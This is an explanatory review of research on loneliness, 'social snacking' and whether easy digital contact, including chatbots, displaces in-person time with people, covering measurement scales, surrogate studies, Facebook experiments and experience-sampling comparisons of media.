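# Social snacking and loneliness: does easy digital contact, including with AI, replace time with people?

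## What is loneliness, and what does the displacement claim say?

Psychologists use the term "social snacking" for easing the wish for company with reminders of other people, such as a photograph on a desk, old messages, or a television series whose characters feel like friends. Messaging apps, social media and, most recently, chatbots have made something close to company available at any hour with almost no effort. Many people suspect that this easy digital contact replaces better contact in person and leaves people lonelier. Researchers call this the displacement hypothesis, and judging it requires being clear about what loneliness is and what could relieve it.

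### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or poorer company, than one wants. The encyclopedia article *Loneliness* (Perlman and Peplau, 1998) traces it to a mismatch between the relationships people have and the ones they want or need. Loneliness can therefore rise when a person's social life stays the same but they want more from it. American high school students, for instance, report more intense loneliness when alone on a weekend evening than when alone on a school night.

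Social isolation means having few contacts, which an outsider could count. The World Health Organization's 2025 news release *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* also distinguishes isolation from loneliness. It estimates that one in six people worldwide is lonely and, from more limited data, that up to one in three older adults is isolated. Someone in an empty marriage may be lonely without being isolated, while a contented hermit is isolated but not lonely. Solitude, meaning time alone that a person has chosen and enjoys, is neither a symptom nor a problem. So a survey showing that people spend fewer hours together is evidence about isolation, but it doesn't by itself show that they are lonelier.

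Perlman and Peplau also describe the sociologist Robert Weiss's distinction between emotional loneliness, which comes from lacking an intimate attachment, as after a bereavement or divorce, and social loneliness, which comes from lacking a network of friends, neighbours or colleagues, as after a move to a new town. A substitute might ease one and not the other. Duration also matters. People who have been lonely for years, rather than for a bad week away from home, tend to blame fixed faults in themselves and have more trouble overcoming their loneliness.

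### How researchers measure it

Most findings about loneliness rest on questionnaires, above all the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Daniel Russell and colleagues first published in 1978. In the 1980 version, people rate how often each of 20 statements is true of them, from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"). Some statements express loneliness, such as "I lack companionship", "I feel left out" and "No one really knows me well". Others express connection, such as "I feel part of a group of friends", and researchers reverse the scores on those before adding up the total. Totals range from 20 to 80.

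The UCLA scale measures loneliness with no direct question about whether a person is lonely, and this affects the results. Perlman and Peplau report that women admitted to loneliness more often than men in all 18 countries of one international survey, while men and women usually score about the same on the UCLA scale. They favour the explanation that admitting loneliness has worse social consequences for men.

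Loneliness scores are fairly stable over time. In Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), results a year apart correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same rank. Large surveys often use a three-item scale instead, with totals from 3 to 9. Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring loneliness*, gave both scales to 1,742 French midwifery students and found that they behaved similarly when scores were treated as a continuous range. Splitting students into "lonely" and "not lonely" was less reliable, because the share counted as lonely varied widely with the threshold. The common threshold on the long scale is a score above 43, but other researchers use 39 or 53. Comparisons of average scores are therefore more trustworthy than reported percentages of lonely people.

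In *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue that the long scale mixes the feeling of loneliness with people's judgements of their social network, which exaggerates the link between the two. This matters for the displacement claim because if someone sees friends less often and so gives a lower answer to "I feel part of a group of friends", part of the rise in measured loneliness is the lost contact counted a second time. The three-item scale stays closer to the feeling, which is why Maher and colleagues do not call it a short form of the long one. Neither scale shows whether a person who talks to a chatbot every night thinks of it as companionship.

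### The need to belong

The standard explanation of why company matters so much comes from *The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995), which proposed that people have a basic drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. To satisfy it, people need frequent contact, mostly free of conflict, with someone they believe cares about them, in a bond they expect to continue. Pleasant encounters with an endless series of strangers are not enough, and neither is a deep attachment to someone one never sees. Baumeister and Leary thought it better if the caring is mutual, but they suspected that the decisive part is the perception of being cared for. If so, a partner that only seems to care might, at least in principle, help satisfy the need.

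Two of their further proposals matter most to arguments about displacement. Satiation means that past a certain minimum, the drive to find more company weakens and each extra relationship adds less. Substitution means that one relationship can to some extent replace another. They drew on several kinds of evidence. A student typically had most of their meaningful interactions with the same six people. Children who had just received a lot of praise stopped working harder for more. Old women without children were happier the more they saw other people, but this was not true of those with children, perhaps because visits from their children already met the minimum. Women in prison, separated from their partners and relatives, formed make-believe families in which some inmates were parents and others were children.

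They themselves considered this evidence neither systematic nor unambiguous enough to count as strong support. For example, couples who grow close see less of their old friends. This may be because the new partner meets the need that the friends used to meet, or because there are only so many evenings in a week. The same uncertainty applies to any technology that seems to crowd out friends.

Later experiments gave satiation better support. *Satiated with Belongingness* (2008) studied people who had just experienced social acceptance or rejection. The accepted people showed poor self-control when the reward was acceptance, which they already had. An offer of cash restored their performance, so they had been able to make the effort but saw no point in it. The experimenters concluded that satisfying the need to belong temporarily lowers the drive for it, while thwarting the need raises the drive.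 Gabriel and Schneider (2024), in *The Need for Social Embeddedness*, object that three decades of this research have looked almost only at one-to-one bonds. If they are right, a study that counts only time with close friends could miss other things people stand to lose, such as membership of a larger group.

### Loneliness as a signal

A need for contact that grows when unmet and fades when met resembles hunger, and some scientists take the comparison literally. A team led by the neuroscientist Tomova (2020) had 40 healthy adults spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. During isolation they had no social media, email or fiction, so the team apparently counted fiction as a form of social contact. By evening 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than in the morning, and as a group they craved contact. The brain scans gave mixed results. The team defined a midbrain area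 involved in wanting in two ways. Under one definition, the area responded more strongly to pictures of social activities after isolation than after fasting, but under the other it did not. Neither showed a significant rise over an ordinary day. The hunger comparison is therefore better supported by what people reported than by the scans.

On this view, loneliness is useful because it pushes people to find company. Social snacking could therefore leave a person worse off if it eases loneliness without providing company. But loneliness does not push everyone equally. Participants who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after their day alone (a correlation of −0.37). Tomova had selected people with good social ties, and nobody scored above 47 out of 80 for loneliness. *This too shall pass*, a study of lonely consumers, outlines an evolutionary theory that could explain such differences.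 According to the theory, being without allies is dangerous, but so is approaching people who may turn hostile, so loneliness can lead people either to seek company or to withdraw from it.

According to NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a US health agency's summary of the experiment, the researchers' vital next question is how much contact, and what kind, is enough to stop the craving.

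### The displacement claim, link by link

As a causal story the displacement hypothesis has four links:

1. Easy digital contact gives some relief from the wish for company.
2. Because of that relief, or simply because of the hours it takes, people spend less time with others in person.
3. The contact they lose was worth more to them than the contact they gain.
4. They end up lonelier than they would have been without the technology.

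Digital contact could reduce time with people in two ways, which lead to different predictions. If it does so by relieving loneliness, a short dose might be enough, and the sign to look for is a weaker wish to see people. If it does so by taking up time, the reduction should grow with hours of use, while the wish to see people should stay the same. In that case the technology need not relieve loneliness, since someone can spend an evening on a feed and feel no less lonely.

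The displacement claim can also fail at several steps. The hours may come out of television or sleep rather than time with people. The lost company may have been poor, and Baumeister and Leary held that time with people one dislikes does not satisfy the need to belong. Or the loss may be real but matter little, because the person was well above the minimum. By that reasoning, losing an hour of company hurts most for people who have little of it, but they also have little to displace.

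The rival stimulation hypothesis holds that online contact strengthens existing relationships and leads to more contact. For example, friends can use messages to arrange a dinner or to keep in touch after one of them moves away. The two hypotheses disagree about the second link, where displacement predicts less time together and stimulation predicts more. Both could be true of different people, or of different uses of the same phone, and the overall average could then be near zero even though time together rose in some cases and fell in others. A chatbot seems less likely to stimulate contact, since there is no friend at the other end to meet. It would have to help indirectly, perhaps by giving a shy person some practice.

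### Reading the numbers

Studies of these links use different scales, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. Tomova's participants averaged 33.2 on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, with an SD of 6.3, so an effect of 0.1 SD would be about 0.6 points for them. Changing one answer from "sometimes" to "rarely" shifts a person's score by a whole point. The general public's scores probably vary more, because Tomova screened for well-connected people. With an SD of 10, an effect of 0.1 SD would be one point. For comparison, single students in Gosling's survey were lonelier than those in a relationship by 0.13 SD.

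If two groups' average loneliness scores differ by 0.1 SD, a person drawn at random from the lonelier group will score higher than a person drawn at random from the other about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Even when the average difference is this small, a few people may have changed a lot.

An indirect effect is the part of the statistical link between two things, here app use and loneliness, that runs through a third, here time spent with people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra daily hour on an app goes with 12 fewer minutes in company, and that each minute lost goes with 0.002 standard deviations (SD) more loneliness. The indirect effect is then 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 SD more loneliness. If the app also directly reduces loneliness by 0.03 SD, the total effect is a fall of 0.006 SD, and a researcher who looked only at the total would miss the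 displacement. Even when an experimenter randomly assigns people to use the app, the time they then spend with others isn't randomly assigned, so the link between that time and loneliness is still only a correlation.

The most common error is to overlook reverse causation, where loneliness leads people to use the technology but the figures make it look as if the technology made them lonely. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 30% of the lonely and 10% of the rest start using a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. Then 60 of the 140 users (43%) are lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%). If the chatbot instead cured a quarter of its lonely users, 32% of users would still be lonely, about twice the rate among non-users.

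Measuring loneliness before people start using the technology helps a good deal, especially since scores change little from year to year. But it does not account for events that change both loneliness and technology use at once. Someone who moves to a new city in March may lose their friends and download the app in the same month, and a survey in January would have missed both. Random assignment removes this problem, but it limits researchers to people who will let chance decide what is on their phone, usually for a few weeks.

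## What is social snacking, and does it satisfy the need for company?

The first step in the displacement claim is that something easy reduces the wish for company. Psychologists called this "social snacking" before most people had a social media account. Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles spoke about it at the 2004 Sydney Symposium, a meeting of psychologists on rejection and exclusion, and published a book chapter on it the following year.

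### From stopgap to junk food

The psychologists große Deters and Mehl explain in *Does Posting Facebook Status Updates Increase or Decrease Loneliness* that social snacking, such as looking at photographs or rereading old e-mails, may help people put up with the lack of real interaction for a while, as a snack tides them over until the next meal.

The chapter's subtitle lists what people can use to serve the need to belong: "social symbols, selves, and surrogates". Photographs and letters are symbols. The social self is a person's sense of being, say, somebody's sister or part of a team, which they can call to mind when alone. Surrogates are stand-ins, such as television characters. The talk's title also connects social "shielding" with the social self. The idea is that people who think of themselves as part of a family or group have some protection when one person rejects them.

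In this version the snack is a useful stopgap, and the talk's title even describes the need as satisfied. The harsher version comes separately from Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who had been developing a theory of "ersatz social engagement" since 1998. As summarised in *Communication via instant messenger* (Green, Hilken and colleagues, 2005), the theory holds that contact through a medium attracts people because it is easy, low-risk and immediately rewarding, but that it may reward them less over the long term. The paper's own evidence was mixed. In an experiment, 42 people talked to a stranger either face to face or by instant messenger, and those who typed were happier afterwards. In a survey of 101 students, internet use did not seem to replace other extracurricular activities. Students who used instant messaging more were less satisfied with their lives, but a single survey cannot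 show which came first.

Green later co-wrote *Social Network Sites and Well-Being* (2018), which argues that these sites benefit people who use them to make meaningful connections. *Knowing When Tech Does (and Doesn’t) Promote Positive Relationships*, a popular essay in Behavioral Scientist on the same framework, applies the term "social snacking" to scrolling through friends' posts without responding. It likens this to eating junk food, which is briefly satisfying but not nourishing.

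The comparison to food covers several claims that predict different things. If social snacking is a stopgap, people feel better briefly and see their friends as often as before. If it is like junk food, the relief is just as brief and they end up no closer to anyone. It replaces time with people only if it also reduces their desire for company. Most of the experiments test only whether people feel better.

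### Three kinds of social surrogate

American adults spend about 56% of their leisure time on television and films and 13% on socialising, even though people are thought to need company much as they need food. Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016) argue in *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* that much solitary leisure has a social purpose. They sort these substitutes for company into social worlds, reminders of others and parasocial relationships.

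Social worlds are stories in which people immerse themselves. In one experiment, participants read passages from either *Harry Potter* or *Twilight* for about 25 minutes and then did a timed word-sorting task. Those who had read about wizards were quicker to pair wizard words with "me", and those who had read about vampires were quicker to pair vampire words with "me". Readers who identified more strongly with the fictional group were also in a better mood and more satisfied with their lives. That last result is a correlation, so cheerful people may simply get more absorbed in books.

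Reminders of others are things that bring real relationships to mind, such as the photographs and letters Gardner described, food from childhood, and friends' Facebook updates.

Parasocial relationships are one-sided bonds with celebrities or fictional characters. They appeal to people because a film star who has never heard of a fan cannot reject that fan. In one experiment, people with low self-esteem felt closer to the person they would like to be after writing about a favourite celebrity than after writing about a familiar television host who was no participant's favourite. People with high self-esteem showed no such difference. In a follow-up with low self-esteem participants, thinking about a favourite celebrity had the same benefit, but thinking about a close friend or partner had none. Both experiments measured how people saw themselves, not how lonely they were.

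Gabriel and colleagues believe that people mostly do not know they use television or books in this way, and the people they survey are highly sceptical of the idea. This belief makes the theory harder to test by asking people, because a denial no longer counts against it. It is also hard to reconcile with one of the main pieces of evidence, in which hundreds of students reported doing this.

### Favourite programmes after a quarrel

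That evidence comes from *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009), which reports four studies of television. According to the University at Buffalo, the first surveyed 701 undergraduates, who said they turned to favourite programmes when they felt lonely and felt less lonely while watching them. Watching whatever happened to be on did not have the same appeal, which counts against the idea that any distraction would do.

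The other studies were experiments. In the first, people wrote about a conflict with someone close to them, which was meant to threaten their sense of belonging, and then about either a favourite programme or watching whatever was on. After recalling the conflict, people spent longer writing about the favourite. In the next, everyone wrote for six minutes. Recalling a conflict lowered self-esteem and mood and increased feelings of rejection, but writing about a favourite programme removed these effects. In the last, people completed word fragments such as "rej___", which can become "reject" or "rejoin". Those who had been thinking about a favourite programme produced fewer words to do with rejection than those who had thought about other television or about a happy event that did not involve people.

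The blogger Neurocritic (2009) pointed out two weaknesses in the experiments. The protective effect was statistically significant for self-esteem and mood, but only a trend for feelings of rejection, the outcome closest to loneliness. Participants also wrote about programmes instead of watching them, and writing fondly about something for six minutes may cheer people up in ways that watching a programme does not. Knowles and Gardner (2012) found that writing about a favourite character similarly protected the self-esteem and mood of people who had just relived a rejection.

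All of this relief came within minutes of the threat, and the threat was a memory. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a symbol can briefly soften a small social hurt, but they offer little evidence about its effect on someone who has eaten alone for a month.

### Comfort food and its replications

Comfort food should work the same way if people love it because it reminds them of those who cooked it. Troisi and Gabriel tested this in 2011 with chicken noodle soup, as Gabriel and colleagues recount. Participants sat alone in a laboratory, where a stranger served half of them canned soup in what they thought was a taste test. Those who considered the soup a comfort food and had just eaten it turned more word fragments into words about relationships. So the soup brought relationships to mind, but the experiment did not show that anyone felt less lonely.

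In a second experiment, participants wrote about a conflict or something neutral, then about a comfort food or a new food. Writing about a comfort food protected against loneliness only in people with a secure attachment style, meaning those who generally trust that others will be there for them. Such people presumably associate the food with warmer memories.

This second result has not held up well. Ong, IJzerman and Leung repeated the experiment in 2015 with several hundred American, Indian and Singaporean participants and did not confirm that comfort food reduced loneliness among the securely attached. An effect that appears in only one personality group is less reliable from the start, because researchers need far more participants to detect it than to detect an effect on everyone.

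In *Threatened belonging and preference for comfort food among the securely attached*, published the same year, Troisi, Gabriel and colleagues (2015) reported two further studies with a different outcome. Securely attached people who had just written about a rejection rated potato crisps more highly than any other group did. In a diary study, securely attached people were also more likely to eat comfort food, though not food in general, when they had felt isolated. In *Can we eat Social Belonging*, Sproesser, Schupp and Renner put 123 people through social exclusion, inclusion or neither and then measured how much ice cream they ate. The effect depended on how strongly a person generally needed to belong. Together these studies suggest that rejection changes what some people want to eat. The failed replication tested a different question, whether the food then makes them less lonely.

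### Who turns to symbolic bonds, and when

Gabriel and colleagues report that lonely people are not the heaviest users of social surrogates, as they should be if surrogates mainly made up for missing friends. Neither chronic loneliness nor low self-esteem reliably predicts parasocial bonds, which are associated with traits that help people make friends, such as extraversion and empathy. They therefore argue that surrogates supplement real relationships and do not replace them. They have also grown uneasy with the word "surrogate", which suggests second best, and sometimes write "symbolic bonds" instead. But the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, because a sociable person can also stay in with a favourite series on a night when friends would have been glad to see them.

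People with post-traumatic stress disorder are a worrying exception. Among trauma survivors, those with more symptoms were more drawn to surrogates when lonely. In a follow-up experiment, some participants thought about a surrogate that meant a lot to them, while others described the contents of their bedroom. Thinking about the surrogate made survivors without the disorder feel more connected, but those with the disorder felt worse.

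In *From love actually to love actually: The sociometer takes every kind of fuel*, Paravati, Naidu and Gabriel (2021) compare traditional ways of belonging, such as family, friends and groups, with non-traditional ones. "Sociometer" is the psychologist Mark Leary's term for self-esteem as an inner gauge of how accepted a person is. They argue that a comfort food or a religious object can move this gauge as a friend does, and that having several sources of belonging is good for well-being. This fits Baumeister and Leary's suspicion that feeling cared for is the decisive part of the need to belong. But the gauge measures only a feeling. A favourite character can't give practical help, such as a lift to hospital, and people who rely on symbols may not notice that they lack this help until they need it.

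The hunger comparison also suggests that people snack when they lack company, but Murray et al. (2025), in *When do real-world rejections motivate people to seek out symbolic social bonds*, found something close to the reverse. They reasoned that people who feel hurt normally protect themselves by keeping their distance, but those who share a flat or family meals with others cannot, and so escape into a world where nobody can reject them.

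Their first study combined four daily diary studies with 2,794 American and British participants. Each day people rated from 0 to 6 how hurt or rejected they had felt because of people they knew, and recorded roughly how long they had spent with others and with favourite programmes, books and celebrities. People spent slightly more time with their favourites the day after a hurtful day if they had also had more company than usual on the hurtful day, but not if they had had less.

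The effect is tiny. For someone who had more company than usual, going from no hurt to the maximum predicted an increase of about 0.06 on a scale of time from 0 to 4. Participants reported no hurt on two-thirds of days. To rule out plain distraction, the researchers looked for the same pattern in time spent on the news and found nothing statistically significant. This is weak evidence against distraction, because the estimates for favourites (0.019) and news (0.013) are well within each other's margin of error.

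The team's second study, preregistered and run before the pandemic, surveyed 691 students about the past week. Students who felt disconnected spent more time with favourite programmes and celebrities if they had also spent a lot of time with friends and family. Again the effect was small, as the combination of feeling disconnected and spending time with others explained only an additional 0.7% of the variation in time spent this way. The combination did not significantly predict time with old photographs and keepsakes or time browsing social networks, which are much closer to what Gardner meant by a snack. People may therefore turn to fiction for a rest from those around them, and to photographs for other reasons.

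### Facebook as a snack

Posting a status update, a short message that a user's friends can read, also looks like social snacking, because the writer has friends in mind but does not have to meet them. In one of the few experiments on snacking outside a laboratory, große Deters and Mehl recruited 102 students at the University of Arizona and measured their loneliness with a ten-item version of the UCLA scale. They told all the students how often they usually posted, then asked a random half to post more for a week. The students also added the researchers as a Facebook friend, so the team could count posts without relying on the students' memory.

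The students asked to post more went from about two posts a week to about eleven. Their average loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell by 0.19, or 0.31 SD, while the comparison group's did not change. Happiness and depression did not change either. The students asked to post more also felt more in touch with friends during the week, and this statistically accounted for the fall in loneliness.

The benefit was about the same whether a large or a small share of a student's posts drew comments or likes. The two psychologists suggest that writing for friends may be enough, as looking at their photographs is, which would make posting a true social snack. But friends responded to 79% of the posts, so few students can have gone the whole week without a response. The team also did not track private messages, calls or meetings. In another survey that they cite, 45% of people said that a status update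 had led to at least one meeting in person in the previous six months. If some of the Arizona students heard from friends because of their posts, the week's benefit came from real contact, and the result supports the stimulation hypothesis. Große Deters and Mehl proposed separating the explanations by having some people write posts that only the experimenter can see.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The final analysis covered 86 students, 37 of whom had received the request. The team had removed seven students from that group for not posting more, but nobody from the comparison group on those grounds, so the groups were no longer strictly random. The groups' loneliness differed by 0.21 points before the week began, about as much as the later fall. The analysis adjusts for this, but with so few students the adjusted result could still be largely due to chance. Students knew what the study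 was about, although many said in the debriefing that they believed Facebook made people lonelier, the opposite of what they reported about themselves.

A week of extra posting also cannot show the effects of years of use. Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch (2011) noticed that heavier Facebook users reported both more connection to others and more disconnection. These are separate feelings, so a person can enjoy a friend's message and still feel that nobody really knows them. They suggest that feeling disconnected drives people to Facebook, and that using it makes them feel connected. When they had students give up Facebook for 48 hours, feelings of connection fell and feelings of disconnection did not change. On this account, Facebook eases the need for company without resolving its cause, such as a quarrel at home or a shortage of close friends, so people keep returning. *The associations of use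 of social network sites with perceived social support* describes the same two-way pattern as coping and reward.

This account explains why surveys can give opposite results. Knowles and colleagues (2015) link more frequent use of sites like Facebook to a stronger sense of connection, while a survey of unmet needs may show that heavy users have more of them. In both cases, the loneliness may have come before the use of these sites.

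### Does a snack reduce the wish for company?

The most direct evidence that social snacking can reduce the desire for company comes from an experiment in *When virtual contact is all you need*, by Knausenberger, Hellmann and Echterhoff. Participants played Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players either share a ball with the participant or leave them out. During a later task, either the Facebook logo or the logo of Flash Player, a piece of software, appeared at the edge of the screen. Among participants who saw the Flash Player logo, those who had been left out expressed more interest in social contact than those who had been included. This difference disappeared among participants who saw the Facebook logo.

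If the result is sound, a reminder of Facebook can weaken the signal that prompts people to seek company, as the displacement claim requires. But the researchers measured only participants' stated interest in contact, minutes after a game with strangers, and not whether anyone then met a friend. Psychologists have also struggled to repeat many findings that depend on such subtle cues. A later study of the same kind of reminder, *I belong but I'm still sad* (2018), found that it increased feelings of belonging but did not help sad people cope with their sadness. Krämer and colleagues have since tested the snacking idea on conversations with a virtual agent.

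Evidence about time use weakly suggests that social snacking does not replace time with people. In the diaries that Murray et al. collected, people had slightly more company in person (a correlation of 0.07) and more contact online (0.21) on days when they spent more time on favourite programmes and books. In their student survey, time on these favourites and social time over the past week had a correlation of 0.29. If one displaced the other, the correlations should be negative. But a day off leaves more time for both, and some people give high answers to every question, so the correlations could be positive even if some displacement occurs.

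Gabriel and colleagues also describe three studies of couples and close friends in which sharing a series seemed to help the relationship. Partners with few friends in common were less happy together only if they seldom watched or read things together. When researchers led people to think about the friends they did not share with their partner, those people became keener to share programmes and films. In such cases the surrogate is part of the time spent with someone rather than a replacement for it, which a survey of viewing hours would not show. The same chapter cites the political scientist Robert Putnam's observation that Americans' television viewing rose as their time in traditional social life fell. Many other things changed over those decades, so the two trends alone cannot show whether television caused the decline.

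Murray et al. used the diaries to test whether people who turned to their favourites on a hurtful day spent more or less time with those close to them the next day, and found no significant effect either way. However, the participants kept the diaries during the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many of them had little choice about whom they saw.

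## Is contact through a screen worth less than contact in person?

Unlike a photograph or a favourite series, a message from a friend comes from a real person who may reply, so it could meet some of the need to belong instead of only easing it for a while. If an evening of messages did as much for two friends as an evening in a café, they would lose nothing by messaging instead of meeting.

### What each medium carries and costs

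| Medium | Signals it carries | Attention it takes | What it costs to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Face, voice, gesture, touch, shared surroundings | Continuous | Being in the same place at the same time |
| Video call | Face and voice, some eye contact | Continuous, often with extra effort to make up for missing signals | Both people free at once |
| Phone call | Words and tone of voice | Continuous | Both people free at once, and a risk of intruding |
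| Text message | Words and emoji | Either person can stop and come back | Almost nothing |

The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer, whose recordings show that people speak fewer words each year, thinks the attention a conversation requires matters as much as the signals it carries. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that nobody can step away from a spoken conversation and look up later what the other person said. Video calls carry nearly as much as meeting in person, but they tire people in their own ways, such as by showing them their own face the whole time.

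Theories from the 1970s and 1980s held that the fewer signals a medium carries, the poorer the contact. They predict that meeting in person is best, followed by video, then voice, then text. Later theories, mostly from the communication researcher Joseph Walther, hold that people adapt by learning to put warmth into words, and that a typed exchange may even become more intimate than a spoken one because people can edit what they write. *Digital contact does not promote wellbeing, but face-to-face contact does* (Newson, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 study that found exactly the order the early theories predict when it measured how connected people felt.

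*Socializing While Alone*, a 2026 review by Dianne Tice, Roy Baumeister (of the need-to-belong theory) and two colleagues, is the largest recent survey of the evidence. It covers more than 1,000 studies and mostly supports the older view. People feel less positive emotion when they interact through technology, and they are often less physiologically aroused. The loss is greater when the exchange is not live. But the review also partly supports Walther, because relationships and trust develop more slowly online and may eventually reach the same level, which a half-hour experiment would miss.

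### Why demanding contact might satisfy more

In *Proposing the Communicate Bond Belong Theory*, Hall and Davis (2016) start from the idea that every social interaction uses energy, but only some interactions, which they call "striving" behaviours, help satisfy the need to belong. In their theory, people want both to invest energy in company and to save it, and the balance depends on how much company they have recently had. After a day of difficult meetings, it may be reasonable to text a friend instead of going out.

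To test the theory, Hall contacted 116 people five times a day for five days and collected 2,722 reports, described in *Energy, Episode, and Relationship* (2017). In Hall's scheme, meaningful conversation, affection, catching up and joking around count as striving. Gossip, small talk and making plans only maintain a relationship. A quarrel drains energy and harms the relationship.

On Hall's account, what matters is how much belonging a person gets for the energy they spend, rather than the effort itself. A quarrel is exhausting and does nothing for the need to belong, while a ten-minute call to a sister may do a great deal for it and take little energy. Low-effort contact is therefore efficient whenever it includes real striving talk. In-person contact has the advantage only if it brings out more of that talk, or if the effort itself tells people something. A friend who crosses the city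 on a wet night has shown that they care, which on Baumeister and Leary's account may matter most. It is plausible that effort helps by showing care, but the studies of energy do not test this directly. For *Social Bandwidth* (2023), for instance, Hall, Dominguez and colleagues collected examples of draining interactions from 309 people and looked at how people recover from them.

In Hall's later experiments, a single good conversation in a day was enough to improve how people felt that day, according to the University of Kansas' *Just one quality conversation with a friend boosts daily well-being, study shows* (2023). Good conversations in person were more closely associated with well-being than good conversations held electronically. Hall has also found, from over 10,000 moments in the lives of nearly 400 people, that less lonely people interact more often. But the University of Kansas'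 *To thrive, get a balanced diet of social nutrition* (2019) counts time alone as part of a healthy social diet, which fits a theory in which people have limited energy for socializing.

### The same people, several times a day

In experience sampling, researchers send short questionnaires to people's phones several times a day and compare each person's calls and messages with the same person's meetings. This is a better test than comparing people who mostly text with people who mostly meet, because those two groups differ in many other ways.

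Fernández, Elmer and colleagues, in *The quality of face-to-face and digitally mediated social interactions* (2025), did this with 385 Spaniards aged 18 to 25, who reported 10,203 interactions within ten minutes of having them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how valued they had felt, how valued they thought the other person had felt, and whether the relationship had become stronger or weaker. The researchers expected meetings to win. The average ratings were:

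- phone calls, 5.24
- meetings in person, 5.08
- video calls, 5.04
- text messages, 5.02
- social media exchanges such as comments, 4.69

After adjustment for place, partner and purpose, phone calls still scored higher than in-person meetings, and social media scored clearly lower. Texting scored only slightly lower than meetings (0.075 points), a difference that was just statistically significant, and video calls did not differ reliably from meetings. Older theories predict a different ranking, since people on a phone call can't see each other's faces.

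The averages differed much more by partner and purpose than by medium. Interactions with close friends and family averaged 5.27, and those with strangers 4.19. Striving talk averaged 5.36, and complaints and conflicts 4.29. Both gaps exceed one point, compared with 0.39 between meetings and social media.

Fernández and colleagues suggest that phone calls do well because people call each other on purpose. Striving talk made up 41% of phone calls and 31% of in-person meetings, many of which are incidental, such as flatmates passing in the kitchen. But their estimate already adjusts for broad categories of purpose, so this explanation requires calls and meetings to differ within those categories too, for example because someone has looked forward to a call home all week. A call may also demand more commitment than sitting in the same room, which would support Hall's account.

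How valued someone felt is also different from how they feel afterwards. *Day-to-day Social Interactions Online and Offline* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered analysis co-authored by Hall, covers both. In its Spanish sample (216 people, 5,116 interactions), meetings and digital contact were of equal quality, yet people felt better after meetings, and the quality of the interaction did not explain the difference. This sample is not independent support for the earlier result, because it reuses most of the same data, from people a survey company recruited for ten days in March 2022. Elmer and colleagues also put all digital contact into one category, so good phone calls and poor social media exchanges may have cancelled each other out.

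People also felt better after meeting in person in most earlier studies. Elmer and colleagues list five in which people were in a better mood or less lonely after face-to-face contact than after digital contact. In a diary study of 527 interactions, *Emotional experiences in digitally mediated and in-person interactions* (2022), people felt lonelier and sadder the less lifelike the medium was, and text was the least lifelike.

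Meeting in person therefore seems to lift people's mood in some way beyond making them feel valued. The cause may be touch, a shared meal or getting out of the house. Another possible explanation is that people go out when they already feel well and text from home when they don't. Experience sampling can't rule this out, because it controls for differences between people but not for whether someone was already having a good evening.

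These studies also don't account for how long each interaction lasted. Each rating describes one interaction, whether it was a two-minute exchange of messages or a long dinner, so equal ratings do not mean that an hour of digital contact can replace an hour in person.

### When researchers choose the medium

Randomly assigning people to a type of contact keeps good and bad evenings from skewing the comparison. Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley (2021) had people reconnect with an old friend by phone or e-mail, and had strangers talk over video, voice or text. According to Newson and colleagues' summary, voice and video led to stronger bonds and more enjoyable conversations than typing. Voice conversations were also no more awkward than typed ones, though expecting awkwardness can lead people to type instead.

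If people avoid calls because they overestimate the awkwardness, they will type more than is good for them, even when a call would be easy. They would then be displacing better contact by mistake, even if no app had weakened their wish for company.

Experiments comparing typed and in-person conversation have reached different results. In Green's 2005 experiment, people who typed to a stranger were happier afterwards than people who met one. In *Social Belongingness Satisfaction As a Function of Interaction Medium* (2014), people felt more belonging and enjoyment after talking face to face than after instant messaging. Both experiments used short encounters arranged by researchers, and a shy person may well find it easier to type to a stranger than to face one. Neither is therefore much of a guide to contact between long-time friends.

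In *Which mediated social interactions satisfy the need to belong?* (2022), Hall, Pennington and Merolla followed 117 people through the day, surveyed 1,747 people in the year after COVID-19 broke out, and ran an experiment that changed how much belonging 303 participants felt to see how this affected their media use. They found that in-person contact was best for connection, and that texting and social media were weaker at building bonds.

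Together with the Spanish ratings, this suggests that the important difference is whether contact includes voice. A phone call keeps most of what people value in contact, and sometimes offers more of it than a casual meeting does. Typing loses some of it, although the loss in any one exchange is small.

### The pandemic as a test

Lockdowns forced the feared displacement on hundreds of millions of people, who lost in-person contact but kept their phones. If digital contact could fully replace time in person, those who had plenty of it should have been all right.

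Newson and colleagues surveyed 6,436 people in April and May 2020, asking them to list everyone they had chosen to talk to in the past seven days and how. Well-being was better among people who had more face-to-face contact, even though meeting was risky and often against the rules, and worse among people who messaged more. The benefit of meeting was smaller for people who thought someone in their household was vulnerable to the virus, but their own vulnerability made no difference, perhaps because they worried more about infecting others than about falling ill. One of the team, Bahar Tunçgenç, concludes in the University of Kent's *How did periods of purely digital contact over the pandemic* that only face-to-face contact was good for well-being.

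That claim is too strong for a single survey. The respondents were volunteers, and 83.5% of them had been to university. They didn't count contact with shop workers or compulsory work meetings, but they could count contact with the people they lived with, so during a lockdown the face-to-face figure partly measures whether someone lived alone. Messaging may also have been linked to low spirits because lonely people send more messages, or because the people who messaged most had the most friends they couldn't see in person.

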